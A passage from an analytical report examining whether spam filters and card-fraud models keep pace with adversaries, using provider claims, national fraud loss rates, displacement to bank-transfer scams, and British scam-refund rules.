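The test would usually catch a filter that bad, but one that blocked one legitimate message in 1,000 would have a 31% chance of a perfect score. Such a filter would block a legitimate message about every 25 days for someone who receives 40 a day.

### What Gmail and Microsoft report about themselves

Most people's mail passes through a few large providers, which don't appear in the public results of June 2026. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure is consistent with the best test results, but nobody outside Google can check it because only Google has the mail and the labels.

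The claim also leaves the denominator unclear. Suppose spammers send 1,000 messages, the provider refuses 900 at the connection because they come from known bad machines, and the filter catches 99 of the remaining 100. The provider can truthfully say that it blocks 99.9% of spam, although its filter catches 99% of the spam it examines. If the provider learns of missed spam from recipients' reports, it may also count spam that someone deletes without reporting as legitimate. A catch rate can't show parity without a false positive rate, because a provider could catch more spam by blocking more legitimate mail.

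Outsiders can open test accounts, as Kanich and colleagues did in the Storm experiment. Gmail's catch rate there works out to 99.993%, but that figure comes from one crude campaign.

Microsoft (2026) compared Defender, its email security product, with competing filters on customers' real mail. Between February and April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats per 1,000 users than the next best competitor among products that screen mail before delivery. Using real mail avoids the problem of artificial test mail, but Microsoft chose the measure, decided which messages were threats and had a product to sell. Cormack warned in 2008 that vendors' interests could conflict with objective evaluation.

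Microsoft also said that Defender removed about 96% of the malicious messages that products caught after delivery. This figure can't include fraudulent emails that no product or recipient ever identified.

Results from customers who run a second company's filter on top of Defender are more informative. In the same three months, the additional filters improved the catch of malicious messages by 0.13% on average and of spam by 0.28%. The gains may be small because Defender misses little, or because the additional filters miss the same messages it does, which is plausible if they all learn from similar examples. Finding out which would require people to check a sample of delivered mail by hand.

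### Forecasts that filters would end spam

Paul Graham argued in a 2002 essay that it was possible to stop spam and that content-based filters were the way to do it. He reasoned that spammers could disguise everything else but still had to deliver their message. In 2004, Bill Gates went further and predicted that spam would soon disappear.

As a forecast of how much spam would be sent, Gates's prediction was completely wrong. Daily spam volume was still rising steeply in 2006, and nearly half of all email is spam 22 years after he spoke. Sending costs so little that spammers could make up for better filters by sending more.

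It was closer to the truth as a forecast of what people would see. By 2007 only a small fraction of spam reached its recipients, and most people found it annoying but kept using email. Cormack's expectations in 2008 were more modest. He called filters "remarkably effective" but thought a final solution to spam was unlikely in the near future. Products that companies kept updating caught nearly all the spam in tests for years, so the record doesn't support, in its strong form, the common belief Cormack reported that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as people invent them. A filter does decline if nobody maintains it. Virus Bulletin saw this in 2009, when one product's licence expired during a trial and its catch rate gradually fell.

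### How far email meets the definition

The best argument for parity on email combines the share of spam with the catch rates. There were up to 400 spam messages per 100 legitimate ones in 2007 and about 82 in 2025. Filters would therefore have to miss nearly five times as large a share of spam as they did in 2007 for inboxes to contain more spam per legitimate message. In the tests, the share missed has fallen instead. The tests overstate catch rates, but the argument holds as long as they don't overstate them much more than they used to.

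That last assumption is the weak point. In July 2009 Kaspersky's filter missed 19% of the spam sent to real staff and under 2% of the trap spam, so a score on trap spam could understate the miss rate for real users tenfold. Since then, attackers have put more effort into mail that resembles ordinary business. Kaspersky's report for 2025 describes fraudsters who create a Google form, write their lure in its description and enter the victims' addresses as respondents, so that Google's own servers send the message. If such mail rarely reaches spam traps, the test scores may have become less representative over time. Even so, millions of people would notice a fivefold deterioration on ordinary spam in their own inboxes.

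The evidence on false positives is thinner. Most products in the 2009 tests blocked between 1% and 3% of a difficult set of legitimate mail, while most of those with public results in 2026 blocked none. That suggests improvement, but the two sets of mail may not have been equally difficult. Spending can't be judged from these sources, because none of them includes what it costs a provider to filter a message or whether that cost has risen.

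For bulk spam, parity since about 2007 is likely for people whose mail passes through a large provider or a well-maintained commercial filter, as long as their providers haven't spent much more to achieve it. Filters are only partly responsible, since sender authentication and the shutdown of botnets also reduced the spam that reached them. Counting missed messages also gives each one equal weight, although one forged invoice in a business email fraud can cost a company more than a lifetime of pharmacy advertisements.

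## Parity measured on card payments

For card payments, the simplest measure of harm relative to traffic is the loss rate, the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments. The card industry expresses it in basis points, each equal to one hundredth of one percent, or one cent per $100. At a loss rate of 7 basis points, thieves take $7 billion from $10 trillion of spending. If spending doubles and the rate stays the same, they take $14 billion, but the contest is still even because they still take seven cents per $100 spent.

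Total losses can therefore rise even as defenders do better against fraud. The trade news site Payments Dive reported that worldwide losses grew by 1.1% in 2023 while spending and cash withdrawals grew by 4.7%, so the loss rate fell. *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), from the trade publication Nilson Report, forecasts that annual losses will rise by 45% between 2024 and 2034, from $33.4 billion to $48.5 billion, while the loss rate falls from 6.4 to 5.7 basis points.

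### Six series of loss rates

The published loss rates cover different cards and payments. Nilson surveys more than 2,000 banks and payment businesses about credit, debit and prepaid cards worldwide, and its figures include cash withdrawals. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* covers cards issued in the United Kingdom, using figures from the trade body's members. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan - Dec 2024* covers Australian cards.

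Europe has two series. *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021 amid the implementation of regulatory measures*, the last report in a European Central Bank (ECB) series that began with 2008, uses data from card networks. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the ECB, uses data from banks and other payment companies. For the United States, the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant Fraud Losses* covers debit and prepaid cards from issuers with more than $10 billion in assets.

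| Cards covered | Earlier loss rate (basis points) | Newest loss rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 6.81 (2022) | 6.43 (2024) |
| United Kingdom | 7.6 (2020) | 5.7 (2025) |
| Europe, older series | 4.8 (2008) | 2.8 (2021) |
| Europe, newer series | 2.6 (first half of 2022) | 3.1 (second half of 2024) |
| United States, debit and prepaid cards of large issuers | 7.8 (2011) | 17.6 (2023) |
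| Australia | 7.0 (2023) | 7.9 (2024) |

These figures are better for following one series over time than for comparing countries. For example, the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023* gives losses of $14.32 billion on $13.007 trillion for American cards, a rate of 11.0 basis points. The Federal Reserve's rate for the same year is 17.6 basis points, but it leaves out credit cards, smaller issuers and cash withdrawals, which Nilson counts.

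The whole fall in Nilson's worldwide fraud rate in 2024 came from the United States. Nilson's figures imply that the rate on American cards fell from 11.0 to 10.2 basis points, while the rate on all other cards stayed at 5.1. American cards had been getting worse relative to the rest, with their share of worldwide losses rising from about 34% in 2019 to 42% in 2023, according to the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide* (2024). Nilson's publisher, David Robertson, credited AI tools for the recent improvement and said that criminals were "no longer outpacing the good guys who fight them". Two years of small declines are weak evidence for that claim, and his wording implies that criminals had been ahead before.

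**United Kingdom.** The British record is stronger. Between 2020 and 2025, annual losses rose only from £574 million to £595 million, while the published rates imply that spending grew by about 38%. UK Finance also gives rates for 2016 to 2019, but they don't match its loss figures. For instance, losses rose by 19% in 2018, while the printed rate fell by 16% that year and rose by 20% the next. Those rates appear to be off by a year, so 2020 is a safer starting point.

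UK Finance also estimates how much fraud banks prevented, which makes it possible to split the loss rate into two parts, much like the measure for spam:

loss rate = attempted fraud relative to spending × (1 − share of attempts stopped).

Counting attempted fraud as losses plus prevented fraud, the figures for 2020 and 2025 are

20.6 × (1 − 0.631) ≈ 7.6 basis points and

18.5 × (1 − 0.691) ≈ 5.7 basis points.

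Attempted fraud rose from £1.56 billion to £1.93 billion but fell slightly relative to spending, and banks stopped a larger share of it. The amount prevented is less certain than the losses because it may include some legitimate purchases that banks refused.

British card fraud rose from 1.8 million cases in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Each case means somebody has to report the fraud or replace a card, even if the bank refunds the money. Relative to spending, there were about 3.8 cases per £1 million in 2020 and 3.6 in 2025. British issuers therefore reduced the money lost per pound spent, but hardly reduced the number of cases per pound.

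**Europe.** The older European series fell from its peak of 4.8 basis points in 2008, a figure in the ECB's announcement of the results, to 2.8 in 2021. The newer series gives 3.3 for 2024. That looks like a setback, but much of the difference comes from a change of definition. The older series included cash withdrawals, which have a low fraud rate, and the newer one counts them separately. The newer report's averages and transaction counts imply about €1.30 billion of fraud on €4.00 trillion of card payments in 2024, and €0.14 billion on €1.35 trillion of withdrawals. Together that makes

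€1.43 billion ÷ €5.35 trillion ≈ 2.7 basis points,

almost the same as in 2021. The two series still differ in which countries they cover and who reports the data, so the match is only approximate. EBA and ECB also warn against comparing different editions of their own report, because companies often revise their data.

Even with an unchanged definition, the overall fraud rate can rise because people shop differently, without any kind of payment becoming less safe. Online and other remote payments made up 22% of the value of European card payments in early 2022 and 28% in late 2024. Fraud took 9.1 basis points of their value in 2024, compared with 0.7 for in-person payments. At those two rates, this shift alone would raise the overall rate from about 2.5 to 3.1 basis points, which is roughly the rise in the newer series.

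**United States and Australia.** The American debit card loss rate rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.5 in 2021 and 17.6 in 2023. More online shopping can't fully explain the rise. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that, for debit cards other than prepaid ones on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, the rates for both in-person and remote payments rose between 2015 and 2021. Prepaid cards had a far higher loss rate in 2023, at 312.6 basis points, but the rate for ordinary debit cards on those networks was still 17.9.

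Hayashi also found that in-person fraud on those networks cost 14.2 basis points in 2023, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area. PINs and other safeguards may account for much of the gap between the American rate and the others. Australia's overall fraud rate also rose by 12% in 2024, mainly because of online fraud at foreign merchants.

### Refused customers, fraud teams and merchants' losses

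None of these loss rates includes false declines, the industry's term for false positives on payments. British issuers may have achieved part of their lower loss rate by declining more legitimate payments, and UK Finance's figures wouldn't show it.

False declines could plausibly cost about as much as the fraud. In the earlier example of a million payments, the model raised about seven false alerts for each correct one. If British issuers had refused honest purchases in the same proportion, £7 for every £1 of fraud they prevented, they would have refused about £9.3 billion of honest spending in 2025, or 89 basis points. Most of those customers would try again or use another card, so the harm would be much smaller than the value of the purchases. But if lost profit and goodwill came to 5% of that value, they would add about 4.5 basis points to the 5.7 lost to fraud.

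That ratio and that 5% are assumptions. An issuer could estimate its own false declines by releasing a small random share of refused payments, as Stripe did, but the national series contain no such results. Vendors sell tools to fix the problem, so they have an interest in making it look large. Mastercard's *The right side of AI*, a vendor's report based on a survey of 300 fraud and risk executives, warns about "time-wasting false positives" and gives the worldwide financial impact of fraud as more than $485 billion in 2024. That is more than 14 times Nilson's figure for card fraud, so it must cover much more than cards and can't be used in place of Nilson's losses to calculate a card loss rate.

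The cost of preventing fraud is easier to estimate, at least for American debit cards. Issuers in the Federal Reserve's survey spent an average of 12.7 cents on each payment in 2023, including their own fraud losses. For the issuers with the most payments, fraud prevention made up 20.6% of costs. That works out to roughly 2.5 cents per payment, or about 5 basis points of the average $46 payment.

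The cost of fraud prevention has been rising. Issuers that spent a cent or less per payment on prevention handled 34.5% of the payments covered by the federal fee rules in 2021, but only 10.6% in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing* (2023) proposed raising the amount that issuers may recover from merchants for fraud prevention from 1 cent to 1.3 cents per payment. American debit issuers have therefore paid more to prevent fraud while the loss rate rose, so they have lost ground rather than kept parity.

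The issuer that runs the fraud model also doesn't bear all the losses. The Federal Reserve's figures include losses to issuers, merchants and cardholders. Multiplying the total rate by each group's share gives the results below.

| Who bore the loss | 2011 (basis points) | 2023 (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Merchants | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Cardholders | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Total | 7.8 | 17.6 |

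The split is approximate because not every issuer reports it. Still, an issuer that looked only at its own losses would have seen an almost even contest, while total losses more than doubled. Merchants' losses grew largely because more people shopped online, where merchants bear more of the fraud losses. These figures also leave out what merchants spend on their own anti-fraud tools and staff.

In Europe, customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024. Their share was as low as 12% in some countries and above 87% in others. Banks in two countries with the same loss rate can therefore have very different incentives to reduce it.

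### Do issuers choose how much fraud to accept?

An economist might object that a steady loss rate is weak evidence about the contest between thieves and fraud models. A shop could prevent nearly all theft by searching every customer, but it accepts some theft because the searches would cost more than the stolen goods. An issuer likewise stops spending on prevention when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of fraud. The loss rate may be steady only because the issuer has reached that point. It doesn't show how low the issuer could push losses, or how much thieves could steal if they tried harder.

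One reply is that the point at which issuers stop spending more on prevention depends on how well it works. If thieves made fraud models less effective, each dollar of prevention would stop less fraud, so issuers would stop sooner and tolerate higher losses. A steady loss rate would then be evidence that the defences had remained effective.

An example shows when this reply works. Suppose thieves attempt fraud worth 40 basis points of spending, and an issuer can halve its remaining losses for every 2 basis points it spends on prevention. The first halving saves 20 basis points, the next saves 10, then 5, then 2.5. A fifth would save only 1.25 and cost 2, so the issuer stops after four, having spent 8 basis points, and accepts a loss of 2.5. The table compares this case with three separate variations on it, with all figures in basis points.

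| Case | Attempted fraud | Cost of each halving | Spent on prevention | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 2 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Attacks double | 80 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Prevention is half as effective per dollar | 40 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Issuer bears only half the loss | 40 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

The reply holds when prevention becomes less effective per dollar, because the total loss doubles. But when attacks double, the loss stays the same and the issuer spends more. The loss rate can therefore stay level while the contest gets more expensive, so parity also depends on spending.

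The total loss can also rise even when the fraud models work as well as before. In the last row, the issuer saves only half of each dollar of fraud it prevents, so it prevents less fraud. The total loss doubles, but the issuer still loses 2.5 basis points because others pay the rest.

American debit cards followed part of this pattern. Issuers' share of the losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while their own loss rate barely moved and the total loss rate more than doubled. Merchants have complained that they still pay issuers a fee of 0.05% of each payment to cover fraud, even though issuers now bear a smaller share of the losses, Chain Drug Review reported. That smaller share changes how much issuers save by spending another dollar on prevention. The fee helps cover their losses but doesn't change that saving, because they receive it however much fraud they stop.

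In the example, however, an issuer that bears less of the loss also spends less on prevention, whereas American issuers spent more. Either attacks increased or prevention became less effective, or both. If attacks in the example quadrupled while the issuer's share of losses halved, the issuer would spend 10 basis points on prevention instead of 8, the total loss would double, and its own loss would stay the same. This would resemble the American record even though the fraud models had not become worse. Worse models could produce a similar result, and the published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

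A falling loss rate is harder to explain by tolerance alone. An issuer that weighs the cost of prevention against fraud losses will aim for a lower loss rate only if prevention has become cheaper or more effective, if attacks have become easier to stop, or if it has to bear more of the loss itself. British banks stopped a larger share of attempted card fraud in 2025 than in 2020, which is consistent with better or cheaper prevention. They may also have spent more than the avoided losses would justify, for instance to satisfy regulators or keep customers' trust, but UK Finance's loss figures don't include what its members spend.

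### What the loss rates can decide

The European and British figures count against the claim that adaptive adversaries must eventually outpace maintained defences. European losses fell by about two fifths relative to spending between 2008 and 2021 and, after adjusting for cash withdrawals, were still near their 2021 level in 2024. British losses fell by a quarter relative to spending in five years, while the value of attempted fraud grew. If fraudsters had been steadily outpacing defences, losses should have risen unless banks were spending much more on defence or refusing many more honest customers. Both are possible, so the figures support parity in fraud losses, but not yet parity that also accounts for false positives and the cost of defence.

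American debit cards fail even the narrower test for 2011 to 2021. Changes in who pays for fraud may explain why issuers let this happen, but merchants and cardholders still lost the money. The rate was almost level from 2021 to 2023, but two years is too short to count as a recovery. Nilson's lower rate for all American cards in 2024 is encouraging, but it combines debit and credit.

The loss rates also can't show how much of the result is due to classifiers, because chips, PINs and stronger identity checks reduce the same losses. They leave out most authorised payment scams, because victims usually pay by bank transfer rather than by card.

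Regulators could answer more of the question by also collecting each issuer's spending on prevention, its share of the losses, and the results of a small random sample of refused payments. Who pays for fraud varies widely across Europe, so this data would allow a direct test of the economic objection that issuers tolerate more fraud when others bear the cost. If they do, countries where customers pay most of the losses should have higher fraud rates and lower spending on prevention than countries with similar shopping habits where banks pay.

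## Displacement: harm that moves outside the classifier's scope

Displacement happens when adversaries move to a channel or method that the classifier does not cover. For example, a spammer might give up email and send his advertisement by text message, which the email filter never receives. This differs from evasion, in which he keeps using email and rewrites the advertisement until the filter passes it.

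Engineers can correct evasion by retraining the filter on the messages that got through, because these are still in the mail system and some recipients will report them. Displacement leaves no such examples, because the spammers have moved outside the mail system. The filter may look more accurate afterwards if the spammers who left were the hardest to catch.

### When the cardholder approves the payment

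Evasion is harder to tell from displacement when a fraudster tricks the cardholder into helping. Suppose a thief has the shoe buyer's card number and tries to spend €600 online. Her bank texts her a one-time passcode, and the thief phones her, claims to work for the bank and persuades her to read it out. UK Finance reports that criminals use such passcodes for single purchases or to register a victim's card in a digital wallet. This is evasion because the payment reaches the bank's fraud model and somebody other than the cardholder is making it, which is what the model is supposed to detect.

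Now suppose she finds the shoes on a fake shop's website and pays for them herself. The model scores this payment too, but engineers trained it to recognise when someone other than the cardholder is paying. Since she is the cardholder, a low score is correct, and the shop's fraud is outside the model's scope.

A classifier's scope therefore depends on what it is trained to detect as well as on the inputs it accepts. The fake shop is a case of displacement by that standard. If the bank starts labelling payments to fake shops as fraud and trains a model on those labels, a swindler who gets past the new model is evading it, even though he is doing the same thing as before.

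### What chips did to copied cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time someone uses the card. A thief can attach a reader to a cash machine, record the stripe's data, write it onto a blank card, and capture the PIN with a hidden camera. A terminal that reads only the stripe can't distinguish the copy from the original.

A chip contains a secret key that never leaves it. For each payment, the chip uses the key to calculate a code from details such as the amount and a running count of transactions. The issuer has the same key and repeats the calculation to check the code. A thief who records a code can't reuse it, because the details change with each payment, and he can't calculate a new one without the key. He can still copy the magnetic stripe that many chip cards carry, but the copy works only at terminals that accept stripes.

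The table gives losses on British cards. The 2016 and 2025 figures come from UK Finance, and the earlier ones are rounded figures from the trade bodies that preceded it.

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | £130 million | £151 million |
| 2008 | £170 million | £328 million |
| 2011 | £36 million | £221 million |
| 2016 | £36.9 million | £432.3 million |
| 2025 | £4.7 million | £423.5 million |

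British banks finished switching to chip and PIN in February 2006, yet losses from counterfeit cards were higher in 2008 than in 2004 because thieves used the copied cards in countries that still relied on magnetic stripes. UK Finance says the lasting decline began in 2008 and credits it to chips in Britain and their later adoption in other countries.

Remote fraud more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Some of the increase was probably displacement, but online shopping was growing quickly and would have attracted thieves anyway. There is little sign that money moved from copied cards to remote purchases after 2016, since losses on both fell. Thieves had to work harder for the money, as the number of remote purchase cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Other thieves steal the real card after watching its owner type the PIN, and losses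 on lost and stolen cards were higher in 2025 than in 2016.

The American rule that pushed merchants to install chip readers took effect in October 2015. By the Federal Reserve's estimates, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. The timing suggests displacement, though remote fraud grew by more than in-person fraud fell. On debit networks such as Visa's, however, the in-person fraud rate was higher in 2021 than in 2015. Many American chip cards don't require a PIN, so a thief can use a stolen card even though he can't copy it.

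In Europe the boundary is geographical, because the 2019 rules on proof of identity don't bind merchants elsewhere. The EBA reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area. Foreign merchants may have more fraud for other reasons, but we would expect a gap that large if thieves look for shops that skip the check.

Chips pushed thieves toward remote purchases, which card-fraud models already covered. The issuer still received a request for each purchase and could score it, and remote losses fell by about a third between 2008 and 2011. Better scoring may have contributed to the drop, along with the passwords that banks introduced for online purchases. Bank transfers were a bigger problem for the models because criminals no longer needed to impersonate the customer.

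### Scams that the victim pays for

In an authorised payment scam, the criminal contacts the victim or waits for her to answer an advertisement. He invents a reason for her to pay, and she logs in to her own bank and sends the money. The money often goes first to a mule, a person who lets criminals use their account, and then to other accounts, and it is difficult to recover. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, found that sending banks got back 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund.

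A model trained on stolen passwords can find such a payment reassuringly normal. Suppose 95% of genuine transfers come from the customer's usual phone, compared with 5% of thefts and 95% of scams. Suppose also that 10% of genuine transfers go to a new payee, compared with 90% of both thefts and scams. When a new payee and the usual phone appear together, a model trained on thefts multiplies the odds of fraud by

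(90/10) × (5/95) ≈ 0.47,

so it rates the scam as less suspicious than an average payment. A model trained on scams multiplies the odds by

(90/10) × (95/95) = 9.

The phone no longer counts in the payment's favour, because scam victims use their own phones as often as anybody else.

Even the second model would raise mostly false alarms. Frontier Economics found that scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, in the year after October 2024. If scams were equally rare by number, about 1 payment in 8,600, then multiplying the odds by nine would mean that only about 1 in 960 flagged payments was a scam. Banks therefore need more features and also need to talk to customers. Staff at several firms described "breaking the spell", their term for phoning people in the middle of a scam and trying to make them reconsider.

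Scams now account for almost half of the payment fraud that British banks report. According to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026), customers lost £316 million to them in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. Unauthorised fraud, in which someone else makes the payment, fell by 2% to £343.5 million. UK Finance believes that better detection is pushing criminals towards scams, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. This may explain some of the increase, but most of it can't be money that criminals used to steal in other ways, because scam losses rose by about £57 million while unauthorised losses fell by about £7 million.

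In 2024, the latest full year with European figures, fraudulent bank transfers rose by 24% to €2.5 billion and fraudulent card payments by 4% to €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. More than half of the transfer fraud, by value, involved manipulating the payer, and Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that this share had increased sharply since 2023. Customers bore around 85% of the losses on transfers, according to FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA*, so many European banks had little of their own money at stake.

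Criminals have also moved from one kind of scam to another. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone real, such as her solicitor, but a criminal gives her different account details. In a malicious payee scam, the victim pays the person she meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster offering fake goods, a fake investment or feigned affection. The table totals UK Finance's figures for each type.

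| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | £220 million | £284 million | £198 million | £139 million |
| Malicious payee | £201 million | £299 million | £262 million | £437 million |

Banks can check whether the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account, which exposes some redirected payments. The check is little help against a swindler who gives the victim the real name on his account, and a victim who trusts him tends to ignore warnings. Investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual. Some of the 2025 losses date from earlier years, because victims of investment and romance scams can take a long time to realise what has happened.

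### Making banks pay for scams

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who lose money to a scam over Faster Payments. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) had planned a limit of £415,000 but cut it after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were very careless, though they rarely do. In the first 18 months, they refunded 88% of the money in qualifying claims (PSR, 2026).

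The rule gave receiving banks a new reason to look for mule accounts. One firm that had not belonged to the earlier voluntary refund scheme told Frontier Economics that the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its controls. The firm built new machine-learning models, held risky payments for checking and watched incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

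Frontier Economics estimated that the value of scams over Faster Payments was 21% lower in the year after the rule took effect than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their traffic cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all. This pattern suggests the new liability mattered, although firms with unusually high rates often improve anyway. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Banks' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds.

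UK Finance, however, reported a 19% rise in scam losses for 2025. UK Finance (2026) explained that it counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. An investment scam from early 2024 could therefore appear in UK Finance's total for 2025. UK Finance also includes international and business payments, which the evaluation left out.

The different dates are a less convincing explanation for 2026, and the first year's reduction may not last. Losses on purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, rose by 24% in the first half of the year, and people usually notice a missing parcel sooner than a fictitious investment. The PSR's narrower count of qualifying claims fell by 6% between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but refunds reached £72.6 million, the highest for any quarter so far.

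Some criminals may also have switched to international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover. After several stable years, personal customers' losses on these transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that £39 million increase was displacement, it offset just over half of the £73 million reduction. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since the spring of 2023, well before the rule. Frontier Economics could not estimate how much of either increase the rule had caused.

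### From pharmacy spam to forged invoices and texts

Bulk advertising needs millions of recipients, which makes it easy for filters to recognise. Phishing, in which a criminal imitates a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or card details, can make more money from each reply. Business email fraud needs only one reply. The criminal hijacks or imitates the account of a supplier or chief executive and asks an employee to pay an invoice or change a supplier's bank details. British cases in which a criminal posed as a company's chief executive cost just over £28,000 on average in 2025, more than ten times what the 347.6 million pharmacy messages in the Storm experiment would have earned.

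If the forged invoice arrives by email and the filter's developers have included such fraud in its labels, this is evasion, and it is hard to stop. A message from a hijacked account comes from the right server, may continue a real conversation, and has no other copies for a spam trap to collect.

Americans reported losing about $360 million to business email fraud in 2016, according to FBI figures, and between $2.7 billion and $3 billion in each year from 2022 to 2024. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints in 2024. The figures depend on victims coming forward, so the early growth may partly reflect better reporting. In Britain, combined losses from invoice scams and impersonation of executives, many of which begin with email, fell from £73.6 million in 2020 to £46.9 million in 2025. Banks' name checks and warnings may explain part of that fall. If so, they stopped fraud that email filters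 had missed.

Scams that began by email now account for 5% of British scam losses, according to Minfin's Ukrainian summary of the half-year figures, *У Британії втрати від платіжного шахрайства сягнули майже £660 млн* (2026), compared with 12% in 2022. Over the same period, the share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% to 23%. Excluding those losses, email's share fell from 12.5% to 6.5%, while the share that began online, for instance with social media advertisements, rose from about 38% to 43%.

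Texts and phone calls account for a much larger share of losses than email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m*, about a third of losses in the first half of 2026 began through telecoms networks, usually by text or voice. But that share was already 45% in 2022, so any large movement from email to phones happened earlier. Even if an email provider had stopped every malicious message in 2026, most of these losses would still have occurred.

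### Is it parity if new channels keep opening?

Suppose thieves take £600 million a year from cards, and the card loss rate stays level. Criminals then start persuading people to send them bank transfers and take another £500 million a year. The card model has achieved parity, but the public is losing 83% more. Level loss rates in each channel mean parity for the public only if no new channel adds losses faster than total payments grow.

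The order of events in Britain supports the view that displacement exposes the limits of fixed scope. When thieves could no longer use copied cards at home, they took them abroad, and losses on remote purchases more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. Scams then grew to almost half of all reported losses, and the growth within scams shifted to types that name checks don't catch. At each step, a model trained for the old problem could go on working well, and the bank could not have learned from its scores that the criminals had left. People had to notice the new losses, decide that they counted as fraud and collect labels. Until they did, customers could remain exposed to a new scam for years, even if the bank retrained its card model every night.

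The opposing case is that defenders did follow the harm, though slowly. Within three years of the change to chips, remote purchase losses began to fall, eventually by about a third. Losses from malicious redirection peaked in 2021 and had halved by 2025. The PSR settled its refund rule in December 2023, the rule took effect ten months later, and scams over Faster Payments fell by about a fifth in the following year. Several firms built or bought new scam detectors during that time. Firms outside the voluntary scheme were the most likely to describe major new investment, and they attributed it to the prospect of paying refunds. Part of the delay was therefore not technical, since these firms could have built their models sooner if they had borne the losses.

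British totals give the second case some support. Reported losses from all payment fraud, including scams, rose 6% from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025, while card spending alone grew by about 38%. Scam losses grew by twice as much as unauthorised fraud losses fell, but not by enough for total losses to outpace the growth in payments. Britain's reported losses over those five years are therefore consistent with parity across channels.

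The comparison starts too late to settle the question, because scams already accounted for 35% of losses by 2020 and no comparable figures exist for the years when they first spread. Reported losses also miss many victims, since only about half ask for a refund, according to a survey that Frontier Economics cites. The European total is even less informative. Banco de España's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* describes the 2024 fraud rate as stable at around 0.002% of payments, but a figure rounded that coarsely could hide a rise of more than half.

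Future classifiers may have to detect scams before any money moves. UK Finance says sharing intelligence with one large online platform improved its detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%. Banks want the law to make platforms and telecoms companies do more and contribute to the cost, which would also reduce the banks' own bill. The British rule does not currently require platforms to refund scam victims, so they lack the incentive that made banks act. The PSR plans to consult formally on its scam policies in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

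## How much of the result other defences produced

While engineers retrained their classifiers, internet carriers disconnected botnets, card networks pressured spammers' banks, and regulators changed how customers approve payments and who bears the losses. Any of these could have reduced spam or fraud, so a falling loss rate is evidence that the classifiers worked only if nothing else caused the fall.

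Dividing the credit is difficult because defences overlap. Suppose spammers send 1,000 messages. A blocklist alone would stop 900, a content filter alone would stop 950, and the two together would stop 990. Switching off the content filter would let through another 90 messages, and switching off the blocklist another 40. Either defence alone would have stopped the other 860 blocked messages, so nobody can say which deserves the credit for them.

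### Proving who sent an email

Email authentication lets a provider check whether a message really comes from the domain it names. Three standards do most of the work:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the internet addresses that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message, which the recipient's provider checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
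- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the sender's address that the recipient sees. It also lets the owner ask providers to deliver, junk or refuse messages that fail.

Spammers can authenticate their own domains, so authentication helps a filter mainly by letting it attach a reputation to each sender. It is therefore an input to the classifier as well as an alternative explanation for cleaner inboxes.

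In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail. Users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has also had to make unsubscribing easy and avoid sending unwanted mail, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Both companies planned to start rejecting a percentage of non-compliant bulk mail by April 2024 and then to reject more, according to Webex's *New Gmail and Yahoo sending requirements*. Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025.

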